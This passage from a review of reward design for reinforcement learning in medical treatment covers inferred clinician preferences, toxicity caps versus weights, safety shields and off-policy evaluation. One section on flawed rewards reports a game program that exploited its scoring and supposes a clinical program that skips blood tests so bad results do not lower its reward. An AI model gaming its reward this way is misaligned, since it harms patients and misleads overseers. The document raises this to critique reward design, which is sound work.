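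Comparisons of completed treatment courses reveal less about how clinicians weigh death. Nearly every clinician will prefer a course in which the patient is cured to one in which the patient dies. Unanimous answers are consistent with any sufficiently large gap in reward between cure and death, so they can't distinguish a penalty of −30 for death from one of −200, although the two imply very different acceptable risks of death. If these answers don't determine the size of the gap, technical settings such as a penalty on large rewards will. To learn the acceptable risk, the researchers would have to ask about risks, for instance whether a dose that cures 85% of patients and kills 15% is better than no treatment.

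### Priorities in order

In a weighted sum, enough benefit can make up for any harm. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, infer an ordered list of priorities instead. Their method, LORI, compares two courses of treatment on the most important outcome and moves to the next outcome only if the difference is too small to matter. It uses preferences between pairs of courses to learn what the outcomes are, how they are ordered and how large a difference must be to matter.

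The cancer experiment simulates tumour volume and white blood cell count over 20 steps, with a decision at each step whether to treat. The simulated clinicians' first priority is to keep the average white cell count at 5 or more, and their second is to keep the tumour small. Half the time they follow the best policy for these priorities, and otherwise they choose at random. An expert with the same priorities compares 1,000 pairs of the resulting treatment courses, making some errors.

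The comparison included two methods that infer a single reward, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the clinicians' decisions, and T-REX, which uses the expert's comparisons:

| Method | New comparisons predicted correctly | How often the expert model prefers its policy to the clinicians' |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 65.6% |
| T-REX | 89.1% | 65.7% |
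| LORI | 92.4% | 71.5% |
| Best possible policy | – | 75.1% |

LORI did best, but its results varied between the five repetitions. Its policy was preferable to T-REX's in 68.9% of direct comparisons (± 15 percentage points). The simulated expert also had ordered priorities, which favoured LORI. When Hüyük and colleagues gave the expert a single reward instead, LORI still came first, but by a smaller margin.

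Ignoring small differences can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose a difference in white cell count matters only if it exceeds 0.5, and three courses have these results:

| Course | Average white cell count | Average tumour volume |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | 10 |
| B | 4.7 | 20 |
| C | 5.0 | 30 |

A is better than B and B is better than C, because within each pair the white cell counts are close and the better course leaves a smaller tumour. But C is better than A, because their white cell counts differ by 0.6, which is enough to matter. No single reward can represent these preferences. People may well have them, but they give a program no clear way to choose among the three courses.

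The team also applied both comparison methods to liver transplants in the United States, using about 2.45 million comparisons between patients who could have received an organ. Need was based on how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit was the extra survival from one. Under T-REX, one day of need always counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit. Under LORI, a difference in need of more than about 65 days outweighed any benefit. This result matches American practice, in which organs are offered according to how sick patients are and clinicians may decline an offer in the hope of a better match. The inferred priorities therefore reproduce an official allocation rule, which individual clinicians and patients might not agree with.

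### Judgements in discharge summaries

Experts rarely have time to compare thousands of patient courses. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, April 2026) instead used the discharge summaries that hospitals already write. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are for patients who died, 3 is for survival with severe lasting harm or a near-terminal course, and 4 and 5 are for partial and good recovery. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment.

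The researchers paired courses with different scores, treated the higher-scoring one as preferable, and gave more weight to pairs with large score gaps and informative summaries. They used these pairs to learn a reward for each four-hour step, based on 48 patient measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressors. The final dataset had 25,370 intensive-care stays.

Three clinicians scored 150 summaries on the same scale. Their agreement with the language model was 0.910 on a measure where 1 is perfect, almost the same as their agreement with each other, 0.917. So the model applied the scale much as clinicians would. This agreement doesn't show that the scale itself is right, because the researchers wrote it into the model's instructions. An abrupt death scores lower than a prolonged one, though some patients would prefer the reverse. The instructions also strongly favour a score of 3 for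 a move to hospice care, even for a patient who wanted comfort more than further treatment.

Tan and colleagues compared their reward with one based only on survival, one based on organ failure and blood lactate, and one based on an early-warning score for vital signs. They used the same algorithm to train a policy on each reward. For every patient, they measured how far the clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations and tested whether this distance was related to the outcome.

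For the new policy, an increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with about 62% higher odds of death, similar to the result for the survival-based policy. It was also associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first seven days. The associations with fewer such days, slower recovery from shock and heavier treatment were all stronger for the new policy than for any of the others. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, though the associations were weaker.

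Such associations don't show that following the policy would help. If a policy always recommended the lowest dose of both drugs, its distance from the clinicians' decisions would be the amount they gave. Clinicians give more to patients who are getting worse, so a greater distance would be associated with more deaths, even if withholding the drugs would have killed many of those patients. A greater distance would also be associated with fewer support-free days, since days on vasopressors don't count as support-free.

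The learned policy is more sensible than that, but it still favours minimal treatment for milder cases. The analysis adjusts for how sick patients were at the start but not for their later deterioration. A random policy, used for comparison, showed weak or inconsistent associations. That doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random policy recommends high doses as often as low ones. A constant low-dose policy would have been a better control. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations and warn of confounding.

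The learned reward is also not fully independent of the outcomes used to evaluate it. Its strongest correlation, 0.59, was with a score for where patients went after discharge, and the language model's input included that destination when it scored the course.

### Clinicians' habits and patients' values

The main objection to all these methods is that they recover clinicians' habits rather than patients' values. The liver result fits it, as do the surveys in which physicians and patients weighed side effects differently. A reward inferred from physicians' decisions would apply the physicians' weights to every patient, and the records would not show that patients disagreed.

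Luckett and colleagues reply that when a doctor asks patients what they want and prescribes accordingly, the records reflect the patients' values. This is plausible, but an analyst may not be able to recover those values from the records. Suppose a doctor can give only the low or the high dose from the three-dose example, where the high dose is better above w = 0.57. Half her patients have w = 0.3 and half have w = 0.8, their charts are identical, and she gives each patient the dose they would want. Any single weight the analyst tries will make half her choices look wrong. Letting the weight depend on age or medical history doesn't help, because the charts are the same. If she ignored her patients' preferences and gave everyone the low dose, any weight below 0.57 would make all her choices look right.

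The deeper difficulty is that each patient has only one course of treatment, so nobody can experience both six months on the full dose and the same six months on half of it. The sepsis study therefore compares different patients' courses and fits a single reward to all the pairs. That reward can respond to a patient's condition, but its trade-offs describe the population rather than any one patient. Inferring how one person weighs efficacy against toxicity requires several decisions by that person in different circumstances. A patient with an acute illness may make only one or two, while a doctor makes hundreds, so the doctor's weighting is much easier to infer.

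Patients could instead compare imaginary courses of treatment, which LORI allows. But the cancer experiment used 1,000 comparisons, far more than a sick person could be expected to make. A questionnaire takes much less effort, but its answers give only an estimate of the preference behind them, as Zitovsky and colleagues recognise.

A reward inferred from clinicians can still serve as a default for patients who would rather not be asked. It can also be used to check weights set by hand, as *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* suggests. If a team's weights imply that a 20% risk of death is acceptable for a cure, but clinicians' decisions imply 5%, the team should find out why the two differ before it trains a program on those weights.

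## Should toxicity be a cost to weigh or a limit to respect?

A clinician who thinks a 20% risk of death is too high for a cure may want the risk to stay below 5%, however good the cure. A weighted sum can't express this limit, whatever the weights, because a large enough benefit always makes up for the harm. *Constrained* reinforcement learning, also called safe reinforcement learning, instead searches for the most effective policy that keeps toxicity below a limit.

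### From a cap to a weight

With d as the cap, the problem is to

maximise expected efficacy, subject to expected toxicity ≤ d

In the three-dose example, a cap of 0.25 on the chance of severe toxicity rules out the high dose, whose chance is 0.45. The middle dose has a better response than the low one, so it is the best remaining choice, and no one has to set a weight to reach that result.

A long treatment allows too many policies to check one by one. Programs therefore usually turn the cap into a penalty, using a formula called the *Lagrangian*:

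efficacy − λ × (toxicity − d)

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The program improves its policy for the current λ and then adjusts λ, which tends to rise when the policy breaks the cap and fall when it doesn't. For a fixed λ, the term λ × d is the same for every policy, so only the rest affects the choice:

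efficacy − λ × toxicity

This is the weighted reward again. Dividing w × efficacy − (1 − w) × toxicity by w gives the same formula, with λ = (1 − w)/w. The middle dose is best for any λ between 0.4 and 1.33, which correspond to the earlier switching points of w = 0.71 and w = 0.43. What differs is the decision people make beforehand. Whoever sets a weight fixes the price of toxicity and learns later how much of it the policy causes. Whoever sets a cap fixes the amount and learns the price later, if anyone works it out. (Xu and colleagues call their *medR* reward a Lagrangian, but its formula has a λ and no cap, so it works as a weighted reward.)

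The price can be surprising. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, object that weights are often subjective and can't strictly control risk. They put caps on hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, in data from DURABLE, a trial of insulin regimens for type 2 diabetes. Patients whose blood sugar was still too high after 24 weeks moved to a second regimen. The benefit was the fall in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the risk score was based on hypoglycaemic events per four weeks:

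| First-stage cap | Second-stage cap | Fall in HbA1c | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.713 | 1.040 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.598 | 0.832 | 0.347 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.471 | 0.844 | 0.311 |

The first-stage cap gives up about 0.55 points of HbA1c for each unit of risk it removes. Adding the second-stage cap gives up about 3.5 points per unit, six times as much. The ratio is rough, because the second-stage difference is no larger than the usual variation between random splits of the data. Still, a team that wrote down weights would at least have noticed that it was weighting the same kind of event differently at the two stages.

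### When only a cap selects the middle dose

A cap of 0.25 still selects the middle dose when its response is only 0.38, the earlier case in which no weight does.

This works only if everyone has to get the same dose. Otherwise, randomly assigning patients to the low or high dose again does better. With even odds, the average toxicity is exactly 0.25 and the average response is 0.45. A program that uses λ tends toward the same mixture, because it chooses the high dose when λ is below 0.75 and the low dose when λ is above it. It would have to compare each dose with the cap directly to find the middle dose.

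Some methods do produce randomised policies. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, maximise a main outcome while limiting how much treatment adds to the probability of an adverse event, and their policies give each patient a probability of treatment. But a coin toss between the low and high doses has an average risk of 0.25, and few patients would call it safe on that basis, because anyone given the high dose faces a risk of 0.45.

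### Average limits and individual limits

The same problem arises without a lottery when patients differ. Suppose half the patients have healthy kidneys and half clear the drug slowly, so they face the higher toxicity risks listed earlier. Under a cap of 0.30 on average toxicity, the best policy that gives each group a single dose is the middle dose for everyone. The risk is 0.20 in the first group and 0.40 in the second, which averages 0.30. If the cap applies to each patient, those who clear the drug slowly have to get the low dose, and the average response falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

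A limit on the average across patients makes sense for a shared resource, such as the beds a hospital needs for patients with severe side effects. But when a harm affects only the patient, one person's low risk doesn't seem to justify another's high risk.

Averages are especially misleading when harm is rare and severe. If the cap is an average of one day of dangerously low white cell counts per patient, 100 patients can meet it with one day each, or with 20 days each for five patients and none for the rest. Zhao argues that limits on expected cost may therefore be insufficient, and that a program may also need limits on individual actions and a clinician with authority over it.

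Simulations by Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, show that a good average can hide large differences between patients. They built simulated sepsis patients from intensive-care records and measured how long blood lactate, a warning sign of poor oxygen supply to the tissues, stayed below 4 mmol/L. A single policy for the whole population, trained by a Lagrangian method, kept lactate below that limit 89% of the time on average across 70 new patients, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 31 points, so most patients must have been below the limit nearly all the time and about a tenth almost never. When each patient had a policy trained on their own simulator, the average rose to 97% and the standard deviation fell to 13 points.

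A limit on toxicity must also specify the period it covers. A 10% cap on the risk of severe toxicity each month allows a 47% chance of at least one episode over six months, if the months are independent. Liu and colleagues' method caps harm separately at each stage and assumes that the harm in a stage depends only on the treatment in that stage. This assumption is plausible for hypoglycaemia but not for nerve damage that accumulates over cycles of chemotherapy.

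### Fixed exclusions and large penalties

Some limits don't involve a probability. A patient with a severe penicillin allergy should not get penicillin, and the simplest way to ensure this is to remove the drug from the list of available actions. In Q-learning, the programmer has to exclude it from the maximum in max Q(s′, a′) as well as from the final recommendations. Otherwise the estimated value of the current treatment may include the benefit of a later drug that the patient will not receive.

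Many programs use a large negative reward instead. Zhao warns against relying on this alone for hard clinical exclusions, because a large enough expected benefit can outweigh the penalty. Suppose survival scores +100, death −100 and a forbidden drug −20. The program will use the drug whenever it raises the predicted chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. A penalty of −100 raises the threshold to 50 points, but the program may still use the drug if it overestimates the benefit. Doctors rarely break such rules, so the records contain few examples of the penalty and little evidence to correct that error. The zero for severe toxicity in the givinostat reward has a similar weakness, because enough good cycles later can make up for it.

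A penalty that is large enough for one drug may also be too small for a more effective one. *Optimal Treatment Policy Estimation for Recurrent Events with a Competing Terminal Event* (2026) enforces its safety constraint with a penalty weight, λ, which the researchers fix in advance and which must be "sufficiently large". Suppose a program choosing among the three doses scores each by its response minus λ times any toxicity above 0.25. At λ = 1, the high dose scores 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 and loses to the middle dose at 0.50. If the high dose had a response of 0.75, it would score 0.55, and the program would choose it even though its toxicity exceeds the cap.

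A method with explicit limits on toxicity can still exceed them. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Lei and Qu, 2026) compares a capped version of its method with a weighted one. The capped version enforces the limits with penalties that grow, up to a maximum, when a policy exceeds them. In simulations with two treatments, it met each limit on new patients in only 11–21% of runs. A policy set exactly at the limit would be expected to meet it about half the time. The weighted version caused more side effects and almost never met the limits.

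In records of 3,683 courses of antidepressant treatment, however, the capped version had about twice the side-effect burden of the weighted one, and the patients who did worst improved less under it. A cap in the formula therefore does not guarantee a safer policy, and someone has to measure the resulting toxicity.

### Putting safety first

Another option is to rank safety above efficacy, as LORI does, with some tolerance for harm. If all risks up to 0.25 count as equally safe, this ranking selects the same dose as a cap of 0.25.

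A hard limit and a safety-first ranking give different results when no dose meets the limit. If the cap were 0.04, the constrained problem would have no solution because all three doses would exceed it. A safety-first ranking would still return the low dose, which has a toxicity of 0.05. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues recommend treating nobody if none of their candidate policies meets the limit. That may be right for a mild condition, but it would leave a fatal one untreated to avoid a side effect.

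### Insulin limits on unfamiliar patients

A policy that stays within its limit during training can still exceed it when used on a new patient. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with eight constrained algorithms that recommended insulin doses and meals in a diabetes simulator. The algorithms had to maximise total reward while keeping total cost below a limit, and both depended on predicted blood glucose. The cost also included penalties for intervening too often, so someone still had to weigh one burden against another before setting the limit.

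The simulator covered type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump, in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine combinations, every algorithm learned from a single simulated patient. Kwon and colleagues then ran the policies for seven simulated days on nine patients they had not used in training. The safety targets included more than 80% of the time in the normal glucose range and a score below 5 on a risk index that reflects dangerous highs and lows. Seven of the algorithms gave these averages:

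| | Training patients | New patients |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 83–89% | 74–78% |
| Risk index | 3.3–4.8 | 5.7–6.6 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none of the seven met either target on new patients. The eighth did badly on both groups. Learning from one patient is an unusually hard test, and a more varied training group would probably narrow the gap. But keeping toxicity within the limit for simulated patients doesn't guarantee the same for real patients, who are always new to the algorithm.

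Kwon and colleagues also added a *shield*, a separate check on each recommendation. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. If glucose is 80 or higher, it forecasts how each likely dose would affect the patient's glucose and penalises any dose that would take it below 80. The clinical limit is 70, and the extra 10 allows for forecast error. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, a dose that passes the check has at most a 5% chance of taking the patient below 70.

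Among patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump, the shield raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for two of the algorithms, to 93% and 95%. Gains were smaller in the other groups, and glucose became more variable for some patients without a pump. A cruder shield with fixed thresholds often did worse than no shield. Its large corrections for high glucose pushed glucose too low, which triggered meals that sent it back up.

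The predictive shield is partly a penalty, because it makes a risky dose less likely without ruling it out. The 5% guarantee covers only doses that pass the check.

### Who should set a personal cap?

Setting a cap requires judgement, just as setting a weight does, though caps may look more objective. Lei and Qu had no established clinical thresholds, so they set their limits at 85% of the average side-effect burden in the data. This ties the acceptable level of harm to how much harm past doctors caused.

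A shared cap can also be too strict for some patients and too loose for others. With a limit of 0.25, a patient with w = 0.8 can't have the high dose, even though it best fits that patient's values. A patient with w = 0.3 would do best on the low dose but gets the middle one, because toxicity below the cap isn't penalised. Some of the lung cancer patients in Silvestri's study would have accepted severe side effects for one more week of life, and a cap that protects other patients would deny them the treatment.

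If the harm falls on the patient alone, the patient has the best claim to set the cap. The chance of severe toxicity a patient would accept depends on the benefit. The same person might accept 45% for a cure but only 5% for a few extra weeks. Patients therefore need to be told the benefit when they are asked what risk they would accept, and their answers then come close to describing a weight. A true cap suits harms that no likely benefit would make up for, such as numb fingers for the violinist. Clinicians still have to set the exclusions that don't depend on values, such as allergies and doses too high for anyone to benefit. Zhao asks researchers to document who chose the objective and which safety rules must never be broken.

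A program could use both a personal weight and a personal cap, using the weight to choose among the doses that the cap allows. Lei and Qu describe a similar hybrid with population-wide caps, but set it aside because specifying both makes the results harder to interpret. Methods with limits for individual patients exist, but Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues report that they are still mostly confined to randomised trials.

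## How can one tell whether a reward is right?

Weights and caps both come from somebody's judgement, and a team that has chosen a number needs some way to check it. The easiest check is to change the number slightly and see whether the treatment changes. In the three-dose example, it does:

| Dose | Response | Severe toxicity | Reward at w = 0.40 | Reward at w = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.090** | 0.108 |
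| Middle | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.080 | **0.115** |
| High | 0.60 | 0.45 | −0.030 | 0.023 |

Moving w from 0.40 to 0.45 changes the best dose from low to middle and quadruples the risk of severe toxicity. Each dose scores best under the reward that selected it, so a team that trains and evaluates its policy with the same w will get a good result at either value. Judging a policy by the reward that trained it is circular, because a good score only shows that the program optimised the reward it was given.

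Comparing the two winning scores doesn't show which reward is right. The middle dose's 0.115 is higher than the low dose's 0.090, but most of the gap comes from the change in w, which raises the low dose's own score from 0.090 to 0.108 without any patient doing better.

A change of dose near a switching point may not matter much. A patient whose true weight is 0.40 loses only 0.01 by getting the middle dose. But if a team settles on 0.40 and the patient's true weight is 0.8, the patient gets a dose worth 0.23 when the best one is worth 0.39.

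### Changing the reward in sepsis treatment

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, tried different rewards on the records of 7,956 sepsis patients. Their baseline reward was the hourly fall in a patient's predicted log-odds of dying within 30 days. They compared it with long-term rewards that combined survival time with organ failure at the end of the stay, balanced by a constant C. With all the long-term rewards, the program gave high doses of fluid more often. At C = 100, it gave the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

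Some of this variation did not come from the reward. When Lu and colleagues retrained the baseline program with different random starting values, the new policies used vasopressors quite differently but had similar estimated values. Leaving past treatment out of the patient's state also raised the recommended vasopressor doses by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. A fair comparison of two rewards therefore needs several training runs for each, and the policies must differ more between rewards than they do between runs with the same reward.

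Very different weights can also lead to similar policies. Riachi and colleagues describe a program for ventilation and sedation whose reward had seven weights. One version used weights inferred from clinicians' decisions, and another set all seven to 1/7. Although the weights differed greatly, the two policies matched clinicians' sedative doses 54.2% and 53.5% of the time. Three random sets of weights matched much less often. Agreement with clinicians was enough to rule out the random weights, but it wasn't enough to choose between the other two sets.

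Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, an Oxford thesis, compares three types of reward on one sepsis task:

- The survival reward is the usual +100 for survival and −100 for death.
- The organ-failure reward penalises persistent or rising organ failure and rising blood lactate, with +15 or −15 at the end.
- The early-warning reward subtracts a score for abnormal vital signs, scaled from 0 to 1, at every step and another 1 for death.

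Luo trained four reinforcement learning algorithms and counted how often each came first across several evaluation measures. The algorithm that came first most often differed between the survival reward and the early-warning reward. Under the organ-failure reward, a model that simply imitated clinicians came first more often than any of the four. Which algorithm appears to treat sepsis best may depend on the reward the researchers picked.

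The coefficients also imply some surprising trade-offs. In the organ-failure reward, a one-point rise on the SOFA scale, which runs from 0 to 24, lowers the reward by 0.125. A rise of 1 mmol/L in lactate lowers it by about 1.52, roughly as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. A clinician could question that equivalence without training a program.

### Rewards that favour the wrong result

More seriously, the early-warning reward can score a death above a survival, because death ends the penalties early. Without discounting, a patient who survives 18 four-hour steps with an average warning score of 0.3 gets a total of −5.4, while one who deteriorates, averages 0.6 and dies after six steps gets −4.6. The formula would let a policy exploit this, though Luo doesn't report one that did.

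Length of stay creates a similar risk, and Zhao warns that it can reward premature discharge. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point for each day in hospital and 10 for a readmission. Sending a patient home two days early then raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of readmission by less than 20 percentage points. If the reward leaves out readmissions, an earlier discharge always scores better. Zhao also points out that a program that rewards patients for taking their medicine may ignore whether the medicine helps.

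Programs can learn to exploit such gaps. Riachi and colleagues cite a program that earned points in a boat-racing game for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle a spot where the targets kept reappearing and never finished the race. They suggest that a medical program could do something similar if it also decided which tests to order. If bad results lowered its reward, it might stop ordering the blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

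A reward based on predicted mortality can be misleading because the prediction comes from patients whom clinicians went on to treat. Someone with falling blood pressure may have a moderate predicted risk because clinicians usually respond with vasopressors. A program that withholds those drugs would still be rewarded as if the risk were moderate, even though the prediction no longer applies.

It can be hard to tell whether the reward or the data is at fault. The earlier sepsis policy, which undertreated the sickest patients, had a reward that penalised high organ-failure scores. Lu and colleagues' baseline reward had no such penalty, but their program also rarely gave high-risk patients maximum doses, although physicians commonly did. Changing the reward might therefore not have fixed the earlier policy.

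### Estimating a policy's results from records

The two methods of off-policy evaluation in the intensive-care benchmark go wrong in different ways. *Importance sampling* multiplies each recorded patient's total reward by a weight:

(probability of the treatments under the new policy) / (probability under the clinicians)

Suppose clinicians give the full dose 20% of the time, regardless of the patient, and the new policy always gives it. Over two months, a patient who got two full doses has a weight of 1/0.2² = 25 and everyone else has a weight of 0, so only about four patients in 100 contribute to the estimate. Over six months, only about one in 15,625 would. *Weighted* importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased.

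*Fitted Q-evaluation* uses all the records and repeatedly fits a model of the new policy's Q-function to

Q(s, a) = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the treatment that the new policy would choose in the next state. The policy's estimated value is the average Q for its first treatment across the starting patients. This avoids the extreme weights, but the model has to guess the results of treatments that clinicians rarely gave. *Doubly robust* methods start with such a model and use importance weights to correct its errors.

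Luo checked these methods on policies that ignore the patient's condition. The table shows estimates from weighted importance sampling, with the clinicians' actual average for comparison. Higher is better:

| Policy | Survival reward | Organ-failure reward | Early-warning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 61.54 | 9.47 | −4.39 |
| Random doses, in the proportions seen in the records | 86.87 | 16.43 | −3.78 |
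| Never any drug | 84.29 | 13.34 | −4.57 |
| Always the maximum dose | −90.47 | −9.44 | −4.60 |

If discounting is ignored, the first column implies that 81% of the clinicians' patients survived and that 93% would have survived with random doses, which is hard to believe. The high score for withholding all drugs probably comes from patients who were well enough to manage without them. That score also depends heavily on the evaluation method, since a doubly robust method scored the same policy at −0.91 on the survival reward instead of 84.29.

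The reward also affects how accurate the evaluation is. Under the survival reward, the value model's errors clustered around 100, the size of the final reward or penalty. Under the organ-failure reward, they clustered around 15. The early-warning reward had a smoother spread of errors, but this doesn't mean it better reflects what patients want.

Riachi and colleagues found an equally strange result in the blood-test study. According to the evaluation, a policy that ordered tests at random 1% of the time obtained more information than the clinicians did, although the clinicians ordered more tests. They suggest that the cause was the study's model of clinicians' behaviour, which may have learned to predict a low chance of testing for everyone.

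Better data could fix many of these errors and narrow intervals as wide as those in the multi-objective benchmark. But it wouldn't settle the weights. Applied to a weighted reward, importance sampling gives

estimated value = w × estimated efficacy − (1 − w) × estimated toxicity

The records can improve the two estimates, but the analyst supplies w. Even with unlimited data, either method could recover at most the response and toxicity columns of the three-dose table, which are the same for every w.

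### Mortality read from the program's own score

Researchers sometimes convert a policy's score into an estimated death rate, which makes it look like an independent result. In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recommend treatment for patients with sepsis or on ventilation. Their reward function favoured survival and better measurements, using constants set by clinicians. The researchers plotted past patients' mortality against the total reward expected from the treatment those patients received. They then estimated the total reward expected from the program's recommendations and read off the corresponding mortality. For ventilation, this gave 12.4%, compared with 18.3% under clinicians.

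This method is weak because the program was trained to raise the same total reward. Suppose a drug lowers lactate without affecting survival. A program rewarded for falling lactate will give more of the drug, which will raise its expected total. Because past patients with higher totals died less often, the method will wrongly predict fewer deaths.

The confidence intervals are also doubtful. The sepsis estimate for medDreamer is 14.25%, but its reported interval begins at 14.6%. A competing program's interval runs from 19.38% to 19.39%, which is too narrow to include all the uncertainty about an untested treatment.

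Tan and colleagues call comparing scores across rewards "ill-posed", so they judged all their sepsis policies on the same list of outcomes. This removes much of the circularity, except for the overlap with discharge destination.

### Checking the reward with clinicians and patients

A team can report estimated efficacy and toxicity separately for policies trained at several weights. Readers can then apply their own trade-off and see where the recommendation changes. Zhao argues that this sensitivity analysis should be a main result of a study. If small changes in the reward lead to very different treatment, the researchers have found a problem with the reward and shouldn't simply choose one version.

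Lu and colleagues suggest looking for recommendations that stay the same across many reasonable settings. Experts could review those recommendations, and epidemiologists could estimate their effects with more stable methods. In the three-dose example, the low dose is best at every w below 0.60 for the patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. Two clinicians who favour weights of 0.35 and 0.55 would therefore choose the same dose for that patient.

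Researchers can also test the method that produced a reward. Tan and colleagues shuffled their quality scores among patients and learned a new reward from the shuffled data. Its correlations with clinical outcomes were at most about 0.12, compared with up to 0.59 for the original. The learning procedure alone therefore doesn't explain the original correlations. But this test can't show whether the quality scale weights death, disability and treatment correctly.

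Clinicians can spot implausible treatment without knowing the reward formula. In Lu's study, the programs were five to seven times as likely as physicians to give vasopressors to patients with low organ-failure scores, which a reviewer would reasonably question. But reviewers may reject an unfamiliar policy that is better than current practice, or approve one that repeats their own habits.

Patients are better placed to check the weight itself. Someone whose questionnaire gives w = 0.5 should prefer the middle dose to the high one. A researcher could describe the two doses without naming them, saying that the first helps 50 people in 100 and causes severe side effects in 20, while the second helps 60 and causes severe side effects in 45. If many of these patients chose the second, either the questionnaire would be giving the wrong weights or a weighted sum would be the wrong way to represent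 their preferences. The test needs choices that were not used to set w.

### Simulated patients

Simulators let researchers run two policies on the same virtual patient and observe both results. Wang and colleagues build the virtual sepsis patients in *MedGym* (June 2026) by combining simplified physiological equations with a neural network that learns what the equations miss. The model predicts a patient's next condition from their current condition, a treatment and a length of time.

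The sepsis reward in MedGym favours lower organ-failure scores and penalises vasopressor use. Lactate isn't part of the reward, so measuring it gives a partly independent check on safety. The virtual patients respond differently to treatment but all have the same reward.

Users can replace that reward, so they could also use MedGym to test personal weights. A researcher could give each virtual patient a different penalty for vasopressors, then compare a policy given each patient's penalty with one trained on the average. This would show how much access to the weights improves a policy, but the researcher would still have to get realistic weights from real people.

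The results also depend on which patients the simulator includes. In a glucose-control simulation in Luo's thesis, the best algorithm scored 170.6 under the original conditions. When the reward stayed the same but the virtual patients varied in how their bodies handled insulin, it scored −151.6, and no algorithm scored above zero.

### Trials with real patients

In a silent trial, a program makes recommendations for current patients, but staff don't see its advice. Researchers can find missing data, delays and dangerous doses before anyone acts on the advice, but they can't observe what would have happened if clinicians had followed it. Zhao recommends moving from silent use to limited decision support and then to controlled trials, with rules for when clinicians may override the program and how those cases will be analysed.

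Insulin dosing by reinforcement learning has reached small trials. In 2023, Guangyu Wang and colleagues published one with 16 hospital patients who had type 2 diabetes. The reward was based on blood glucose. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and no patient had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from being in hospital. It also wasn't designed to test whether the reward matched each patient's priorities.

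A randomised trial could compare personal weights with one shared weight, but its average results could be misleading. Suppose again that half the patients have w = 0.3 and half have w = 0.8. The shared weight gives everyone the middle dose, while personal weights give the first group the low dose and the second group the high dose:

| Trial arm | Response | Severe toxicity | Average reward at patients' own weights |
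|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.185 |
| Personal weights | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.223 |

Dosing by personal weights looks worse overall on both response and toxicity, yet each group of patients gets the dose it prefers. Patients who care most about avoiding harm have less toxicity, and those who care most about benefit have a better chance of response. To detect this, researchers would need to measure how each patient weighs benefit against harm before randomisation and analyse the two groups separately.

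They would also need a much larger trial than the insulin study. If response and toxicity occur independently, a trial would need about 1,300 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the last column at the usual 5% significance level.

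## What do surveys of reinforcement learning in healthcare conclude about rewards?

Someone has to choose the rewards that such a trial will compare before it can run. Since at least 2019, reviewers of the field have criticised how researchers make this choice, but they disagree about whether the solution is better engineering or a more open discussion of values.

### The complaint of 2019

Yu and colleagues published a broad survey, arranged by medical application, in 2019 and revised it in 2020. They acknowledge that some outcomes, such as vital signs or deaths, are already numbers, but write that most healthcare programs rely on simple numerical rewards defined in advance. These rewards are difficult to define precisely and can be misleading.

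Yu and colleagues use the 2009 cancer reward as their example, which gives −60 for death and +15 for a cure. Such a reward needs thresholds and weights to trade efficacy against toxicity. They object that these depend heavily on clinicians' personal experience, which varies, and call the numbers somewhat arbitrary. The numbers may strongly influence the learned treatment, but it is unclear how changing them would alter it.

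These are two complaints with different solutions. If the trouble is that clinicians differ, ten oncologists could meet and agree on w = 0.5. But that would still be the wrong number for a patient whose own weight is 0.8. (The 2009 reward is also an awkward example of clinicians' varying experience, since a team in a biostatistics department chose its points.)

Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies:

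- **Preferences.** Clinicians could rank states, treatments, whole courses or policies from most to least promising instead of scoring them.
- **Multiple objectives.** A program could keep benefit and harm separate and look for policies on the Pareto front.
- **Inference from behaviour.** A program could estimate the reward from past treatment, which Yu and colleagues consider the hardest of the three.

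They cite only seven studies that tried preferences or multiple objectives, in cancer, schizophrenia and the ordering of laboratory tests. They criticise all seven for assuming static preferences or fixed objectives. In medicine, the right reward can change with time, the clinical situation and the patient's physical and mental condition. A program can account for much of this using the patient's recorded state, but it can't detect a change in the patient's preferences unless somebody asks again.

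### Remedies with errors of their own

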